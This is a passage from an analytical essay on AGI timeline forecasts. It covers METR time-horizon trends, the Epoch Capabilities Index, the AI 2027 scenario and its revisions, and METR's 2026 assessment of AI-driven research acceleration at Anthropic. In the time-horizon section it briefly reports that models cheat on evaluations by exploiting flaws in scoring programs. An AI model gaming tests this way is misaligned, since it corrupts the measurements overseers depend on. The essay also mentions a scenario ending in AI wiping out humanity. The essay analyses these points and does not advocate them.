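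It isn't clear which of these rates will last. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, attributes the fast pace to reinforcement learning. Companies at first used very little compute for it, so they could multiply that amount quickly, but they can't keep doing so once it takes up a sizable share of their compute. *METR Time Horizons* therefore forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

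An extrapolation of a related measure erred in the opposite direction. Researchers measured models' time horizon without letting them write out their reasoning, and predicted from data up to April 2026 that it could pass seven minutes by 2028. In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that GPT-6 Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes.

### From a 12-hour horizon to a working year

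Suppose that AI could do a programmer's job once its horizon reached a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Growing from 12 hours to 2,000 is a 167-fold increase, or about 7.4 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, it would reach a working year 657 days after February 2026, in late 2027. If it doubles every four months, it would get there in mid-2028, and if it doubles every 196 days, in early 2030.

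The 2,000-hour threshold is a guess. Some programming work depends on what people have learned over many years on one project, so the right threshold might be ten working years. An employer may also want AI that succeeds more than half the time. The 80% horizon starts at 1 hour 10 minutes and has grown at about the same rate as the 50% horizon, so it would take longer to reach the same target. The table shows how many years each target would take from February 2026.

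| Target | Doublings | At 89 days | At 4 months | At 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours, 50% success | 7.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 20,000 hours, 50% success | 10.7 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| 2,000 hours, 80% success | 10.7 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 20,000 hours, 80% success | 14.1 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 7.5 |

The dates range from late 2027 to 2033, though every cell uses the same measurements of the same model. Requiring tasks ten times as long delays the date about as much as requiring 80% success rather than 50%, because Opus 4.6's 80% horizon happens to be about a tenth of its 50% horizon.

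The table assumes a constant doubling time, but some forecasters expect it to shorten. As Todd puts the argument in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a system that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months too. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in 1.8 years instead of 2.5. After 40 months it would become infinite, which would mean only that there was no longer any length of task at which people did better.

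A reader of Todd's essay replied that junior developers who are good at projects lasting a few weeks aren't necessarily as good as senior developers at leading projects lasting several years. In METR's data up to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than one that reaches infinity in a finite time. But the disagreement is about horizons far beyond those in the data, so the fit can't settle it.

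### Objections to the time horizon

METR's tasks are cleaner than most work because they come with full instructions, need no knowledge of a particular company, and have a clear standard of success. METR accepts this criticism. It compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who would need longer than someone familiar with the project. It also found that AI did worse on messier tasks and that AI's results dropped substantially when people judged the whole work.

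METR replies that horizons in other fields have grown at similar rates from different levels. If the horizon for some job were only 1/32 of the one for software, AI would reach any given task length five doublings later, or between 1.2 and 2.7 years at the rates in the table. This is a good answer for work that someone can score, but a weaker one for work such as choosing what to research, where nobody has shown that there is a trend to extend. Software tasks are at least the right kind for predicting when AI will replace programmers.

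The 50% standard is also low for anyone who wants to use a model's work without checking it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that this model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks and be very sensitive to faulty tasks.

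Even the two published figures depend on the shape of the fitted curve. METR calculated that if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon would have nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, although its performance would have been strictly better. The 50% horizon would have fallen because removing failures on very easy tasks makes the curve steeper, so it drops to 50% at a shorter task length.

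The shortage of long tasks is a more serious problem. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on only five of those. It estimates the length of the others, and about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. A few tasks can therefore change a result a lot. Opus 4.6's horizon drops by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, without the tasks METR has made public, mostly because the model did very well on a handful of public optimisation problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems.

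One of METR's corrections for inaccurate task lengths puts Opus 4.6's horizon at 7 hours 38 minutes. Starting a forecast from there would delay it by only 0.65 of a doubling, or between two and four months. But METR found that the correction makes little difference to models older than Opus 4.5. If only the newest horizons are too high, then the recent trend is too steep. That would matter more, because every later doubling in the forecast would come too soon.

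By May 2026, the best models were too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. That month, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. As of early October, this was still the chart's last logged update, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026).

Models also cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR searches for such attempts and has people review them. In June 2026 it estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored these attempts. The highest figure is 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

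Counting a cheating attempt as a failure makes sense for an employer, who can't use the result, but it may understate what the model could have done without cheating. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, so the many forecasters who relied on the trend had no dependable measurement of the strongest models after the spring of 2026.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is less affected by a shortage of one kind of task, because it combines many benchmarks (37 when Todd wrote about it in the spring of 2026) into a single score for each model. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is from the same set of results. It can therefore compare a recent model with an older one even if they were tested on different benchmarks, and extend the series after models have saturated the easier benchmarks.

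The score has no natural unit, so a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the leading score at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. Epoch AI believes the leading score began rising faster in early 2024, at about the time METR's time horizons also began growing faster.

Extrapolating the ECI gives a future score but not a date for AGI, since nobody knows what score an AGI would have. Forecasters use the index to compare the speed of progress between periods, or link it to a measure with a clearer meaning. For example, the AI Futures Project found that the leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI.

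### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. The company automates coding in 2027, uses its AI to speed up research, and has superintelligence before the end of the year. In one of the two endings, AI wipes out humanity around 2030.

Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's pace was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Kokotajlo later said that by the time they published it, they already expected a slower pace. They wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. A detailed forecast is less likely to be true than a vague one, but it forces its writers to commit to specific claims.

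The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that Gary Marcus called the narrative "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". He is right that a story with so many specific events will almost certainly be wrong about some of them. But the detail also lets readers check the story against what happened. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the project concedes that this doesn't seem to have happened. Chinese models in the scenario are about six months behind OpenBrain's, and the ECI suggests the real gap is about seven months.

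In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's speed, up from about 65% in its April assessment. A discussion in the newsletter Second Thoughts criticised the 65% figure because it came mostly from benchmark scores and data centre construction. The project itself estimated that AI's acceleration of research and development had reached only 17% of the predicted level. The overall percentage therefore depends on which measures are averaged, and the measure furthest behind is the one most closely tied to what happens next in the scenario.

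### The model behind the dates

The project's numerical forecasts come from separate models. The current one, the AI Futures Model, dates from December 2025. Its main early milestone is the automated coder, an AI good enough at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the original version, a forecaster chooses the time horizon an automated coder would need, and the model converts this into a level of effective compute. It then simulates how effective compute grows to that level, including the extra growth from AI helping with research.

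In April 2026, Kokotajlo thought an automated coder needed an 80% horizon of one year. In the table above, simple extrapolation at four months per doubling reaches that horizon in the autumn of 2029. His median was mid-2028, more than a year earlier, and the difference must come largely from the assumption that the trend will speed up.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about whether the doubling time will shrink. The update therefore added two other methods.

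Their favourite extrapolation uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They extrapolate the uplift's excess over 1, because an AI that gives no help has an uplift of 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the excess, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast for an automated coder is May 2028.

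The current uplift is hard to measure. METR found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study it thought was biased downwards, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an internal survey. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 today implies an automated coder in spring 2029, and an uplift of 4 implies one in September 2027.

The other new method fits a curve relating the leading AI company's revenue to its ECI score, and extends the curve to the revenue a company with an automated coder might earn. Revenue is hard to fake, but it depends on prices and on how much compute a company sets aside for customers, as well as on how capable its AI is.

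Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would be, because the same person chose the parameters for each method and the same model processed them. Lifland and his colleagues say they tried not to look at the results before choosing parameters, but admit they may have favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

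### Later, then earlier

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 | scenario: 2027; early model: December 2028 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | – | – | new model: 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
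| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Brendan Halstead's median: January 2029 |

Lifland's forecast moved from 2030 for the superhuman coder, the milestone used in 2025, to early 2032 for the automated coder. The automated coder is a somewhat easier milestone, so the delay was larger than the difference between the two dates.

News outlets reported that the December revision postponed a doomsday prediction for 2027. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* that they had never been confident of AGI in 2027. Lifland's median of 2030 supports this, since he had already set it more than a year later than the early model's output to allow for possible errors in the model.

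Three months later, the forecast dates moved earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that new models and METR's new tasks showed a faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months, but it reflects his judgement about the threshold rather than measured progress. The medians for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, also moved about a year and a half earlier.

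The dates in August were earlier still. The forecasters had not previously agreed on whether their dates allowed for government intervention and other slowdowns. In August they stated that their dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, and this clarification may explain part of any difference from the earlier rows.

### What revisions can show

A well-calibrated forecaster's probabilities change, but not in a direction anyone could predict. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2028 and expects the coming year's evidence either to raise this to 70% or to lower it to 30%. She must consider the two outcomes equally likely, because if she thought the rise was more likely, she should already have given a figure above 50%.

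This rule applies to the probability of a fixed event by a fixed date, and a median can keep moving later without breaking it. Someone who thinks an event has a one-in-five chance of happening each year will always have a median about three years ahead. Each year that passes without the event moves that median a year later, even if the forecaster learns nothing else. A forecast that keeps slipping may therefore be reasonable, though it can also be a sign that the forecaster keeps extending a deadline without learning from missing it.

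The AI Futures Project moved its dates later and then earlier, which is consistent with unpredictable revisions. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is not a fault in itself. But three revisions are too few to show that the forecasters are well calibrated, and forecasters who revise too much each time can also move their dates back and forth.

There is some reason to suspect this, because much of the field changed its forecasts at the same time. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), its host recorded a video on why so many experts had come to expect AGI later, and opinion was already swinging back by the time he published it. Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. If many people revise their forecasts because of the same few models, their agreement is not much better evidence than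 one forecast.

Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved about two years earlier between January and August 2026. His 80% interval in August ran from January 2027 to April 2030, little more than three years. Another two-year shift would cover well over half of that interval, so either new evidence will be much less surprising from now on or the interval is too narrow. Lifland's median is only about two years later than Kokotajlo's, but his 80% interval runs from June 2027 to October 2070, which leaves a 10% chance that an automated coder takes more than four decades to arrive or never arrives.

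More data should narrow such ranges on average, but the AI Futures Project told a reader of its blog that another year of evidence could also widen them. If progress is slower than expected, probability shifts to the 2030s and beyond. The project expects compute and the number of researchers to grow more slowly then, so the same amount of progress would take more years.

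## Autumn 2026: evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The AI Futures Project's forecasts of August 2026 depended on how much AI would speed up AI research, and outsiders had little evidence about that beyond what AI companies published about themselves. On 5 November, METR released the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Five days later, the AI Futures Project moved its main forecasts forward to 2027. How much faster progress could become depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

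### When a speed-up sustains itself

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left open whether better machines would improve themselves faster than the remaining problems got harder. A simple growth equation states the condition exactly:

growth rate of S = k × L^λ × S^(−β)

- S is software quality, meaning how much capability developers get from a given amount of compute. Its growth rate is a percentage per year.
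- L is research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it.
- λ sets how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice the labour doubles the pace. If it is lower, some of the extra researchers duplicate one another's work.
- β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.
- k is a constant.

Now suppose AI does all the research. Software twice as good can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L grows in proportion to S. The growth rate then varies as S^(λ−β), and each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Doublings get shorter if λ is greater than β, get longer if λ is smaller, and stay the same length if the two are equal.

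The table gives the length of each doubling in months for some invented values, assuming that the first takes a year.

| Doubling | λ = 1, β = 0.7 | λ = 0.7, β = 1 | λ = 1, β = 0.7, fixed compute for experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 9.7 | 14.8 | 13.8 |
| Third | 7.9 | 18.2 | 15.8 |
| Fourth | 6.4 | 22.4 | 18.2 |

With the first pair of values, any number of doublings fits into 64 months. Something would stop the process before quality became infinite, but by then quality might already be very high. With the second pair, AI still does all the research and improves itself, but the improvement gets slower and slower.

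The last column adds a bottleneck. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and chips can't be copied like software. Suppose labour and experimental compute, C, matter equally, so that L^λ becomes (L^½ × C^½)^λ. If C stays fixed, the exponent on labour falls from 1 to 0.5, which is less than β, so progress slows instead of exploding. If companies keep adding chips, C grows and progress slows less, but its pace then depends partly on how fast factories can make chips.

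Nobody knows the values of λ and β for AI research. The assumption that L grows in proportion to S also fails while people still do much of the work, because a better model replaces or assists only part of the labour. METR's staff were studying this problem before the Anthropic investigation began. In July, METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a new paper about whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

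### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. The team also examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, records of how much staff used AI, and Anthropic's own forecasts for a future model. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

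The central measurement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025, using their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR found as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

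METR's overall judgement was more cautious. It thought Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its staff disagreed among themselves. They had reason to expect no such speedup, because easy improvements run out and progress depends heavily on compute. A large acceleration would therefore need a remarkable increase in some other input.

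The public could not have made this measurement because three of the models were unreleased. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October and that METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic's technical documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had reported an acceleration of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

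### Why the acceleration might be smaller

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the scores. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR tried other ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, though most were close to two.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, which would make its later acceleration look larger than it was. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor basis for judging Anthropic's. The figure of 1.9 is too high under the first explanation but not necessarily under the second.

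The philosopher Toby Ord reached 1.4 by a different method. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez reports his argument that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models. Such runs tend to produce a one-off jump, which can make the trend in scores look steeper even if the underlying pace has changed less. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* likewise suggests that the jump at Mythos Preview might be temporary and that later models might return to a slower pace.

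The three later, unreleased models partly test whether Mythos was a single jump followed by growth at the old rate. If it was, adding them should have lowered the estimate, but the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes that the public models alone could fit a single jump but the full set can't. This is good evidence that some acceleration continued after Mythos, though it doesn't rule out Ord's figure of 1.4, which is also an acceleration.

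All these figures come from tasks that can be scored by a program or against a clear standard, so progress on vaguer work may have sped up less. The index can also miss real gains. Rodriguez cites METR's observation that AI's mathematics scores were not rising much faster than before, even as AI systems were solving famous open problems.

### What METR attributes to AI

METR guesses that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. If benchmark growth is now 1.9 times its old rate, AI alone would account for a pace of about 1.7 times the old one, since 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72.

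Some of the reasoning is public. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. Rodriguez says a burst of hiring, a new supply of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. The timing also fits, because the pace picked up around the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. One researcher told METR that Anthropic had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks."

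METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but not most of its reasons for them. It acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that the public must rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

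That judgement deserves some weight, because METR saw far more than anyone else outside Anthropic and had no fee at stake. But other researchers can't check it for mistakes that would change the answer. Open data or assumptions allowed researchers to find such mistakes in the scaling formula for language models and in Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, years after each was published. There is therefore much better public evidence for the benchmark acceleration than for the 80%.

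Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. That analysis would help outsiders check the 80% figure only if it included some of the data Anthropic had removed from METR's report.

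### The laboratories' own measures

Anthropic had been publishing measures of AI's contribution since the spring. They vary enormously because they measure different things.

| Measure at Anthropic | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 8 times the 2021–2025 level by the second quarter of 2026 | counts quantity, not value |
| Speeding up a piece of training code | from about 3 times (May 2025) to about 52 times (April 2026) | one narrow task with a clear score |
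| Success on the hardest, least-specified coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months | covers only coding |
| Share of AI research work that Claude "leads" | from under 1% (February 2026) to 26% (August 2026) | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | about 12 times in October 2026 | informal polls |

The first figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. Tom's Hardware, which reports the next two, notes that the figures are self-reported and unaudited. The fourth is Anthropic's automation index, published in September. In that index, "leads" means that Claude does the work under human supervision, so 26% is not the share of work that Anthropic has handed over entirely.

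A huge speedup on one task can produce a modest speedup overall. Suppose that writing code takes 40% of the time in a research project and AI makes it 52 times faster. The other 60% takes as long as before, so the whole project goes only about 1.6 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the figure would be only about 1.7. Researchers can gain more by rearranging their work to do more of what AI has sped up, for example by testing ten ideas instead of choosing one, but tests of coding speed can't measure that additional gain.

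The polls are the weakest evidence of the five. Staff reacted with emoji on Slack to say how much the latest model had sped them up, and their answers were about twice as high as those for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR considered the answers very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor. A May review by METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and cited research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

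OpenAI also surveyed its staff, but asked what they would give up to keep their best AI. Their answers imply a much smaller gain. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold as two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, or Anthropic must expect it to become that fast. AI's work on research, rather than compute or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause of the speedup.

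In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than twofold. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in that assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. The report's private version was less firm about the twofold limit. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in that version, Anthropic put its central estimate slightly below twofold and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding twofold "seems plausible". METR calculated a 1.97-fold gain from one of the indicators in the private version.

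The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thought that Anthropic had crossed it by November. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic then said so itself in a filing for its stock market listing, citing the current pace and what it expected from its next models.

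### How much faster must the researchers be?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works out how much faster in three stages.

1. Capabilities improve through more training compute and through better software. Suppose that each used to contribute half of the growth. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it.
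2. Better software requires both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and compute for experiments stays on trend, the labour has to increase by the square of the improvement, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the same labour achieves less after several months. Cotra therefore guesses that AI's contribution now has to be about tenfold.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt defines this measure, which he calls serial labour acceleration. A tenfold gain means that each researcher works as if they had ten days for each calendar day. This is more than the gain from replacing each researcher with a team of ten, because such a team gets less than ten times as much valuable work done per hour. The speedup has to apply to everything a researcher does, including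 meetings and thinking.

Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate fits well with the staff's figure of 12. The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first accepted similar reasoning. He had tested METR's finding against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. He then changed his mind about what the finding implied. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models.

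If the pace of research rises with the square root of the number of researchers, working seven times as fast has the same effect as having 49 times as many researchers. A company would then prefer one researcher with AI to 49 without it. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject that trade.

OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount or compute they would give up to use the best current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40% of headcount or 30% of compute. By the same square-root rule, 40% of headcount implies that the newer AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast. Tadepalli estimates that this would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

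However, the comparison's baseline, GPT-5.2, could already program well, so the answers leave out whatever researchers had gained from using it instead of no AI. The answers also come from a different company, and a median researcher may not see gains that a few heavy users produce. Tadepalli expects the true gain to be higher than the survey implies, though not by much. The survey is more useful as a reason to distrust the polls than as an estimate of AI's effect at Anthropic.

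### Compute for experiments and the DeepMind comparison

Tadepalli also thinks it extremely likely that Anthropic gave its researchers more compute for *experiments*, because more productive researchers can make better use of it. METR did not rule out this explanation, though it was confident that *training* compute had not started growing faster. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the growth rate of experimental compute would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 without any help from AI.

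An increase of 0.24 would explain about a quarter of the acceleration if the pace is 1.9 times the old one, and more than half if Ord's figure of 1.4 is right. Tadepalli expects experimental compute to be roughly as important as AI, which fits Ord's figure better.

The distinction matters because money, electricity and factories would limit an acceleration that comes mainly from experimental compute, as in the last column of the first table. Even if Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made it worthwhile, it can't double its chips as cheaply as it can run another copy of a program.

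Google DeepMind's recovery is weaker evidence against a large role for AI. By mid-2026, many observers, including Tadepalli, no longer counted it among the leaders. In the autumn its Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon models scored very well, although its published results on automating research looked closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. If AI research assistants were decisive, a company with weaker ones should have fallen further behind. But DeepMind caught up only in public models, and Anthropic and OpenAI may still have much better models that they haven't released.

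### Whether the pace will keep rising

Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. If AI doubles the pace of research, the next model arrives sooner and speeds up research further, so two years' progress takes one year, then six months, then three. This is the case in which λ is greater than β.

One year of progress at double speed doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. Suppose that AI multiplies research labour by ten once, with no further increase. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, the pace of progress at first rises about 3.2 times. It then falls as improvements get harder, and returns to its old level once software quality has risen 3.2-fold. Someone who measured progress early in that period would see a large speedup, even though the pace was already falling. To distinguish a temporary speedup from a sustained acceleration, researchers need to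 know whether the growth rate keeps rising as the models improve.

METR says its estimate might be too low, partly because there were signs that some growth rates had risen further. It also saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute that would stop progress in the next twelve months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it is not confident in its final view. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so the strongest published evidence for compounding is METR's statement that it found no clear obstacle.

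The feedback loop is also incomplete so far. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work will matter more soon. On 30 November, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI still could not create its own successor but might soon be able to, according to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*. Until AI can do the whole job, the need for human work limits how much research labour each better model adds.

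### The AI Futures Project's November revision

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027. They define a SAR roughly as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given only a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. In November, the group also gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. All these forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

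METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. The forecasters took it to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November had been under 4% in the fastest version of their model. They used several methods to work out new dates.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
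|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of their own speed-up | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for automated research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations in the older model that match an AI-driven pace of 1.7 | February 2027 |

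Most of these methods do not assume that automation will speed up progress further. Extending the recent pace in a straight line is enough to reach a SAR in 2027. The forecast still depends on the recent pace being real and the chosen threshold being right. For example, Anthropic's automation figures cover the tasks that were easiest to automate, and progress from 26% to nearly everything may be less steady than progress from 1% to 26%.

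As in August, the methods are not independent, because they all rely on METR's findings or Anthropic's data about itself, and more than one uses the staff polls. When the forecasters also required their simulations to match an acceleration of only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later. They warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, but doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

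The last row treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that METR had an 80% chance of reporting such an acceleration if it was real and a 10% chance of reporting one by mistake. After such a report, someone who had given the acceleration a 4% chance should raise that to 25%, not 100%, and someone who had started at 20% should raise it to 67%. The forecasters had good reason not to trust their model's 4% completely, but their analysis of what went wrong reached no strong conclusion about why it was so low.

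Other people also now expect faster progress. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and now says he was seriously wrong. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt says METR's findings make superintelligence within one or two years much more likely. He also reports that Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Both were responding to METR's report, so their revisions add no new evidence.

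### From AI research to other kinds of expertise

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) might not be superhuman at anything else. Tadepalli's most basic objection is that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, while the dispute about superintelligence is largely about what happens afterwards. In the AI Futures Project's model, the step from a SAR to TED-AI is another stage of AI research, so faster research would make TED-AI arrive sooner. People who expect superintelligence much later usually deny this, because they think AI will need data from other fields, which a company can't produce just by running more AI researchers on its chips.

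A SAR might design a much better learning algorithm for drug development in a week, but if the algorithm needs results from clinical trials, those would still take years. Mathematics has no such delay, because a program can check a proof at once. Many other kinds of work, such as running a company or judging a legal strategy, fall somewhere between the two.

A SAR could reduce this problem by finding ways to learn from fewer examples, as people do. It could also build simulations or use existing data more efficiently. It is unclear whether that would be enough, and METR's data don't help answer the question because the AECI covers tasks with clear answers. Those data give no reason for someone who believed in October that AI would get stuck on vaguer tasks to change their mind.

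Tadepalli treats TED-AI as equivalent to superintelligence. It falls somewhat short of Bostrom's definition, since an AI could match the best expert in every field without greatly outperforming any of them. Such an AI would probably not stay at that level for long if it could also do AI research faster than people. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are compatible with Tadepalli's objection. Its forecasters consider a SAR likely in 2027, but the least confident of them gives TED-AI only about a one-in-three chance by the end of that year.

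## Why the long-run consequences are harder to predict than the date

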